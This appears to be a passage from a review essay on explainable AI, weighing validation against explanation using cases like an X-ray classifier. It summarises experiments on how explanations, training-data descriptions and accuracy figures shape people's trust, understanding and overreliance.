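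Comparing a patient with the documented test group helps only for factors that someone thought to record. The developer of the X-ray classifier compared results by age and sex but not by scanner. A doctor at the third hospital could have found that her patient matched the test group in age and sex and still have had no warning about the scanner. An explanation might have revealed that the network relied on a texture that the hospital's scanners blur, but only if the explanation described the network accurately and someone understood what it implied.

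The hospital could also monitor the results. Among the first 20 patients with the disease, it should expect the network to miss about eight. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of missing eight or more would be only about one in 2,400, so the hospital would know that something was wrong. But by then the network would have missed eight people, and it might take months to discover that they were ill. It would be safer to run the network on stored X-rays from earlier patients whose diagnoses are known. This requires no explanation of the network, and it would catch the problem before anyone relied on it.

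### Institutional explanations and the role of context

Some authors accept that doctors and patients need an explanation but doubt that it has to give the reasons for the network's output. Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning propose *institutional explanations*, which describe how people tested and approved a system and how they monitor it. Blackman and Veerapen quote a passage with a similar view, that explaining how a machine works, how its developers trained it and in which contexts it works may be enough to justify using it.

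At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Boris Babic of the University of Toronto said that people take prescription drugs without understanding the biology because they know regulators have examined them. He and fellow panellist Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard agreed that people currently place too much value on mechanistic explanations of AI.

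For the X-ray classifier, an institutional explanation might be that a regulator approved this version, that the hospital tested it on 500 of its own X-rays in March, and that a committee reviews missed cases every month. A patient learns more from this than from "it is right nine times in ten", because it gives her a reason to expect the figure to hold at this hospital and to stay accurate. But that reason depends on the institutions doing their jobs, and the patient has no way of knowing if, for example, the committee never meets.

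Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also take a middle position. They would make validation central to regulation but warn that it must not excuse opacity. They argue that developers should still invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit to fairness or oversight is large. Ursin and colleagues would require more explanation when the stakes for the patient are higher.

Hildt argues that the need for explanation depends on the tool and on how people use it, so general principles are not enough. She compares the emergency-call network with three other systems. An emergency dispatcher has seconds to decide, so any explanation would have to be clear at a glance.

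A tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults combines a trained model with rules drawn from medical guidelines and from an experienced clinician. If the model and the rules disagree, or the rules mark a case as complex, the tool refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. In a preliminary study, the trained model alone was about 85% accurate, while the combined tool reached about 94 to 95% at a clinic. Some of this improvement may come from passing difficult cases to a person, but the result suggests that using explainable parts does not have to reduce accuracy.

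In another project, researchers trained three networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but a post hoc method highlighted partly different brain regions for each. Nobody knows whether the networks relied on different regions or the method misrepresented them. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures, or a doctor who received only one heat map, would not have known that the highlighted regions differed.

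Hildt's fourth example is a system that gives advice on ethical dilemmas in medicine, such as whether to continue a treatment. It made the same recommendation as ethicists in 75% of test cases. Hildt doubts that such a figure measures accuracy, because these dilemmas usually have no objectively correct answer. Validation cannot replace reasons here, since a patient would want to know whether the advice reflected her own values. Mary's case raises a smaller version of this problem, because a system that ranks treatments by "success" can be tested only after someone has defined success, and Mary might not share a definition based on survival alone.

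Hildt expects that people may need fewer explanations once a tool has a long record of good results and someone monitors it regularly, especially if the risks are low. She notes that this, too, needs empirical study.

### Whether reliability explains an output

A test showing that the X-ray classifier is right nine times in ten can be a good reason to rely on it, but does not explain why it flagged a particular patient. The figure is the same whether or not the classifier flags her, so it cannot explain why she was flagged rather than cleared. Like the barometer in Craver's example, the figure supports a prediction without explaining the outcome.

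The figure can help explain why people rely on the classifier. If the patient asks why the hospital uses it, or why her doctor ordered a scan after the flag, the test results may be part of the answer. Institutional explanations are explanations in this sense, because they give people's reasons for relying on a system. Mishra's "statistical explanation" also justifies the doctor's trust in the network's ranking, but doesn't identify what produced that ranking.

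In one version of the case, Bjerring and Busch imagine that the network puts Mary's risk of developing breast cancer at 92%, and she asks why her risk is so high. She might be asking why the network gave that figure, why she should believe it, or what in her body or her life makes cancer likely. Test results can answer only the second question. Requiring an explanation of the output would not guarantee an answer to the third, because even a perfect account of the network's calculation might show only that it relied on things that accompany cancer without causing it.

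An explanation can also undermine an output. A doctor who learns that the network flagged an X-ray because of a pacemaker wire has less reason to believe the result. A convincing heat map therefore cannot replace a test of the network's reliability.

Under the EU court's ruling on credit scoring, a credit agency could not just tell an applicant "our scores are 90% accurate", however thorough its tests, because that figure would not help her find and contest a mistake in her data. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the X-ray classifier, good test results from its own patients would justify the purchase better than explanations of a hundred individual outputs.

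A doctor treating one patient can use an explanation together with test results. Half of the 180 flags in the developer's test were correct. Suppose an engineer finds that pacemaker wires caused 20 of them, and that only two of those 20 patients had the disease. Of the other 160 flags, 88 were correct. A doctor who knows that a wire caused her patient's flag can then lower her estimate of the chance of disease from 50% to about 10%. If she knows that something else caused it, she can raise her estimate to 55%. The explanation makes the estimate more precise, but she can put a number on it only because someone checked how often flags of that kind were correct.

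## What people understand and trust after a partial explanation

A doctor who learns that a pacemaker wire caused the X-ray classifier's flag can work out that her patient is probably healthy. But she may not, and she might even trust the flag more because it came with a reason. Experiments on partial information about AI systems have mainly measured whether people feel informed, trust the system, can predict what it will do, and make better decisions with its help.

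A partial explanation can change some outcomes without changing others. After reading a leaflet about the classifier, a radiologist might feel well informed and accept more of its flags, yet be no better at telling which flags are wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) uses similar categories, grouping the 97 papers it reviews by trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and AI. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), the results of such studies are often inconsistent.

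### What medical professionals ask for

*The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) compares the legal debate about explainable AI with the concerns of French medical professionals. Desmoulin and her colleagues held 15 interviews, typically one to three hours long, with people who work on cancer in Lille, Lyon, Paris and Toulouse. She also analysed forms on which seven neurologists assessed a prototype that helps doctors choose treatments for multiple sclerosis. The interviewers did not steer the conversation towards explanation, so people who mentioned it did so unprompted.

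Several participants described AI systems as black boxes, and one pathologist worried about "small biases here and there" that could tip a decision. But they did not conclude that hospitals should avoid opaque systems, and were much more interested in the training data and the tests. One oncologist pointed out that doctors know which patients a drug trial included, and said they would need similar information about a model's data. An oncologist also recalled trying IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that suggested cancer treatments, on a few cases in front of the hospital's specialists. The specialists recognised three of its suggestions as mistakes.

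The participants did want some kinds of explanation. A radiologist preferred one program for reading mammograms to another because its maker had told her what its scores meant. A score of 63% meant that 63% of such images in the program's database had shown cancer. This helps a doctor interpret the score but does not explain how the program calculated it. The neurologists all supported a section of the prototype called "Explanation of Results", which describes the databases and displays the results in several ways but does not explain the algorithm.

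Desmoulin warns against inferring that proof of effectiveness is all doctors need. Her participants all helped develop medical AI, so they may have cared about data partly because they could influence it. Doctors who only use the finished product might have other priorities. None of the participants volunteered an opinion on what patients should learn about the design or operation of these systems. The study also shows only what professionals ask for, and they might make better decisions with something else.

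### Descriptions of training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, tested whether ordinary users can use the kind of information a datasheet contains. They wrote short questions and answers about how developers had collected a system's training data, whom the data covered, and what problems the data had. In a first study, they showed a prototype to 17 people, 16 of whom thought such information could affect their trust in a system. One of the two machine-learning experts in the group feared that the public would not understand the information, and that a list of known problems would provoke complaints even about fair systems.

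After this study, the researchers removed the questions about who created, funded and maintained the dataset, because participants understood the answers but found them of little use. A regulator or journalist might need those facts, so whether users find a fact useful is a poor test of whether a document should include it.

In the second study, 27 people read descriptions of training data for four imaginary systems. The data for two of them had obvious faults, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. The median ratings were:

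| | Balanced data | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| "The explanation gave me an idea of the data" (1 to 7) | 6 | 6 |

The participants felt equally well informed in both cases but trusted the systems with faulty data less. In interviews, 22 of them said their trust depended on what the description contained, while the other five trusted the systems more simply because someone had published a description. A hospital that publishes an honest account of a weak classifier could therefore gain some undeserved trust. Training in machine learning made no significant difference to the ratings, although groups of eight to ten people are too small to rule out an effect.

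Anik and Bunt did not include a group that read no description. The systems with faulty data were always the ones that recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions, while the other two assessed university applications and recognised voices. Some participants may have distrusted a bail program whatever its data. Anik and Bunt also did not ask participants to predict what a system would do. One participant inferred that a model whose data included only 1% Indian applicants might judge them badly, but only a test on Indian applicants could confirm this.

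Studies of model cards have also mostly recorded what readers say about them. In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people about ordinary model cards and interactive ones, which let readers try the model. The participants included analysts without formal training in machine learning, who needed guidance, plain language and visible warnings to understand the cards. Interactivity may improve understanding as well as satisfaction. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment in which 199 people studied an algorithm that predicted admissions to graduate school. Those who could interact with an explanation understood the algorithm better than those who saw a fixed one.

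### How accuracy figures change trust

A doctor may read in a model card that a classifier was 90% accurate in a test, but she will also see how it does on her own patients. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine these two kinds of evidence. Their participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. After 20 cases, they learned how often they and the model had been right.

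In the first experiment, some of the 1,994 participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy in earlier tests, and the others were told it was 60, 70, 90 or 95%. The model then made the same predictions for everyone and got 16 of the first 20 right. Before participants learned this score, those who had been told 90 or 95% followed the model more often than the rest. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. After they learned the score, it accounted for only 1.4%.

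A second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60 and 90%. If the model had got all of the first 20 cases right, people still followed it more when the stated figure was 90%. If it had got only 11 right, the stated figure made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50 or 90%, and the model did well or badly on the first 20 cases but made identical predictions for everyone afterwards. People followed it more if it had done well earlier. With this larger gap between the stated accuracies, the stated figure still influenced people who had seen the model do badly.

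This is a fairly sensible way to combine the evidence. By Wilson's method, 16 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 58 to 92%, so the participants still had reason to consider the earlier test. Eleven correct answers out of 20 are compatible with 34 to 74%, so an accuracy of 90% on such cases is implausible. But the participants received clear feedback after 20 cases, whereas a doctor at the third hospital might not learn for months which patients the classifier had missed, and might rely on the developer's figures until then.

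Yin and colleagues measured trust by what people did as well as what they said, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone. But people's behavior does not show whether they were right to follow the model. A 10-cent bonus for each correct answer had no detectable effect on trust, though the researchers caution that people might behave differently when lives are at stake.

People may also give weight to the wrong figures. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between models that predict whether an offender will reoffend. Participants paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the data were relevant. Someone choosing an X-ray classifier this way might prefer one trained on 200,000 images from unfamiliar scanners to one trained on 20,000 images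 from the hospital's own scanners.

### How much detail helps

An explanation can contain false statements, leave out important facts, or do both. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied these faults separately. They define *soundness* as how truthful each part of an explanation is, which is close to fidelity, and *completeness* as how much of the system the explanation describes.

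Researchers gave 17 people up to eight songs chosen by a music recommender, with printed sheets that explained the choices. The recommender combined the votes of 100 decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no rules. The soundest explanation showed some of these trees. A less sound one replaced them with a single tree that imitated their votes, and the least sound one used a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations added information about similar listeners, the recommender's confidence and the overall process. The researchers then scored how accurately each participant could describe the system.

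People who received the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores. Those who received equally sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst, perhaps because they concentrated on the complicated trees and neglected the simpler sheets. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who received the least sound explanations, even though these were very complete. One participant could not understand why the recommender's explanations kept including loudness and nothing else.

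Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding, but each group had only four or five people, so this is only suggestive. A researcher also sat beside the participants and asked about every song, so they studied the music recommender more closely than most users would. Even so, every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a full list of what it used.

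More information can also reduce trust. In 2016, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course whose classmates graded their essays. A statistical program adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the program adjusted grades, and some also saw the original grades from their classmates. The average trust scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, were:

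| Information | Students whose grade was lower than expected | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students' trust was highest with the middle amount of information, while the amount made no clear difference to the other students' trust. However, the third group received a different kind of information as well as more of it. A student who saw that her classmates had given her essay very different grades had a new reason to doubt the result, so her lower trust may have been justified.

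The trust score was an average of four ratings: how well students felt they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their classmates. It therefore combines students' sense of understanding with their trust. Kizilcec did not test whether students could predict how the program would adjust a grade, so the experiment does not show that a moderate amount of information is best for understanding.

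In a later experiment, Anik looked at whether people could find faults in a system (*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, 2026). Thirty-two people read either a summary or a detailed description of the training data for a program that recommends property, presented all at once or in steps. They then wrote critiques of the program, and Anik assessed these for depth, accuracy and attention to problems with the data.

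People preferred the summaries, but wrote the best critiques after reading the detailed description in steps. They found reading in steps about as demanding as reading a summary. Those who received all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who read a summary. Only about eight people read each version, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that asking readers which explanation they prefer can lead a designer to choose the less useful one. A model card could begin with a page on the classifier's purpose and main error rates, and let readers open the results for each scanner and age group.

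### Why people overestimate their understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices, and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. Ylikoski describes how they re-rated their original understanding after explaining, after answering questions about the device, and after reading an expert's account. Their ratings fell sharply, and many were surprised by their own ignorance. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately.

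Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes:

- People can see how the parts of an object fit together while they look at it, and wrongly assume that they have this knowledge in their heads.
- Someone who knows what the brakes of a car do may feel that she also knows how they do it.
- It is hard to tell when an explanation is complete, so people cannot easily test themselves.
- People rarely have to give explanations, so they seldom discover that they can't.

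The first two causes could easily affect someone reading a heat map, since she can see and name the coloured area without knowing what the network responded to there.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system that predicted the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan. For each prediction, the explanation showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the risk from the average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points.

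The researchers supervised 40 participants by video and had 107 others work alone online. Participants explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the system worked, predicted its output in eight cases, and then saw the correct answers. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

| Average rating after… | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
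| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| describing how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel better informed, but they averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of eight. Supervised participants averaged 2.85, and random guessing would give about 1.9. Making predictions hardly changed the online participants' ratings of their own understanding. After they saw the correct answers, they were less confident than before they had seen any explanation.

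Chromik and colleagues gave the prediction test only to people who had seen explanations. Participants may have beaten random guessing only because they had seen the system's predictions for many other borrowers. The experiment therefore shows that explanations increased confidence, but not that they improved participants' predictions.

Ylikoski argues that scientists probably suffer from the illusion too. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations. Scientists at the edge of knowledge also have no expert answer to compare with their own, as participants in the psychology experiments did. And they have to judge work outside their specialism, often by its reputation. He presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

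The hypothesis is relevant to research on neural networks because researchers can be as wrong as anyone else to feel satisfied with an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues judged for themselves how often their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. A better check is to predict what a model will do after a change, then make the change and compare the result, as they did with the features for Texas.

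### Explanations that make a system look better than it is

Even an explanation with no content can affect trust. In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a food recommendation program with 30 people, divided into three groups. One group received real explanations, one received none, and one received sentences that had the form of an explanation but conveyed nothing. The group that received empty explanations reported trust similar to that of the group that received real ones, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. For the X-ray classifier, an empty explanation might be "The system flagged your X-ray because its analysis gave that result."

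An explanation with real content can also raise people's opinion of a system without showing them where it fails. *EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people made drawings for a program to recognise. Those shown similar drawings as an explanation felt they understood the program better and rated it more capable. Drawings that the program might have confused with theirs did not always improve people's opinion of it, because they exposed its limits. These drawings may be more useful to someone deciding when to rely on the program.

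*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations help people find a system's weakness. The researchers chose cases where a system that answers questions about pictures was right about a colour image but wrong about the same image in grey. They showed the answers to 160 people, half of whom also saw explanations, and asked them to judge whether the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials. The explanations did not help people identify the weakness, and generally made the system seem more competent whether or not its answers were correct.

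People may also infer more from a true explanation than it states. A doctor who reads that a slightly wider shadow would have raised a patient's score may conclude that wider shadows always raise scores. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one fills gaps in the other. In this case, the hospital could add that a 20 mm shadow in the same place would have lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.30.

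### Whether people predict and decide better

Many researchers still measure whether people find explanations convenient and satisfying. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), for example, tested an explanation tool on ten novices and ten experts to assess its usability and their satisfaction. Such a test helps improve the tool's design, but a tool can be pleasant to use and still leave people with false beliefs about a model.

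Asking people to predict a system's next output is a better test of understanding, but it is hard to score. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict the moves of a program playing a game on a 36-square board. A random guess on an empty board is right less than 3% of the time, so if only exact answers count, almost everyone does badly and a real improvement may go unnoticed. The researchers therefore give partial credit according to how highly the program rated the chosen square. Someone who picks the program's second choice scores better than someone who picks a square it rated very low.

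People who can predict what a model will do may still fail to correct its mistakes. An experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which inspired the design of Yin and colleagues' study, compared models whose workings people could see with models whose workings were hidden. Seeing the workings did not make people significantly more willing to follow a model's predictions, and it made them worse at noticing large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

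Researchers testing whether explanations improve decisions have to count how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Participants who received explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, even when these were wrong. People and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this advantage.

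Suppose radiologists without explanations accept 80 of the 90 correct flags in the X-ray classifier's test and 50 of the 90 wrong ones. They judge 120 of the 180 flagged patients correctly, because they accept 80 correct flags and reject 40 wrong ones. If explanations lead them to accept 88 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, they judge only 88 + 20 = 108 patients correctly. A study that measured only trust would record an improvement, because the radiologists would accept 158 flags instead of 130.

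How people receive advice can matter more than the explanation that comes with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before accepting an answer, for example by requiring them to decide for themselves first. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists this among attempts to reduce overreliance. The designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation, but people liked the most effective ones least. Anik found a similar conflict between what people prefer and what helps them.

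A chatbot's explanation is usually text it writes to support its own answer. In an experiment with 308 people published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that such explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. This agrees with the earlier results on other kinds of AI. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give readers something to check.

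Mark Steyvers and colleagues, also in 2025, compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations increased readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressing uncertainty therefore helped readers more than adding detail did, although it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.
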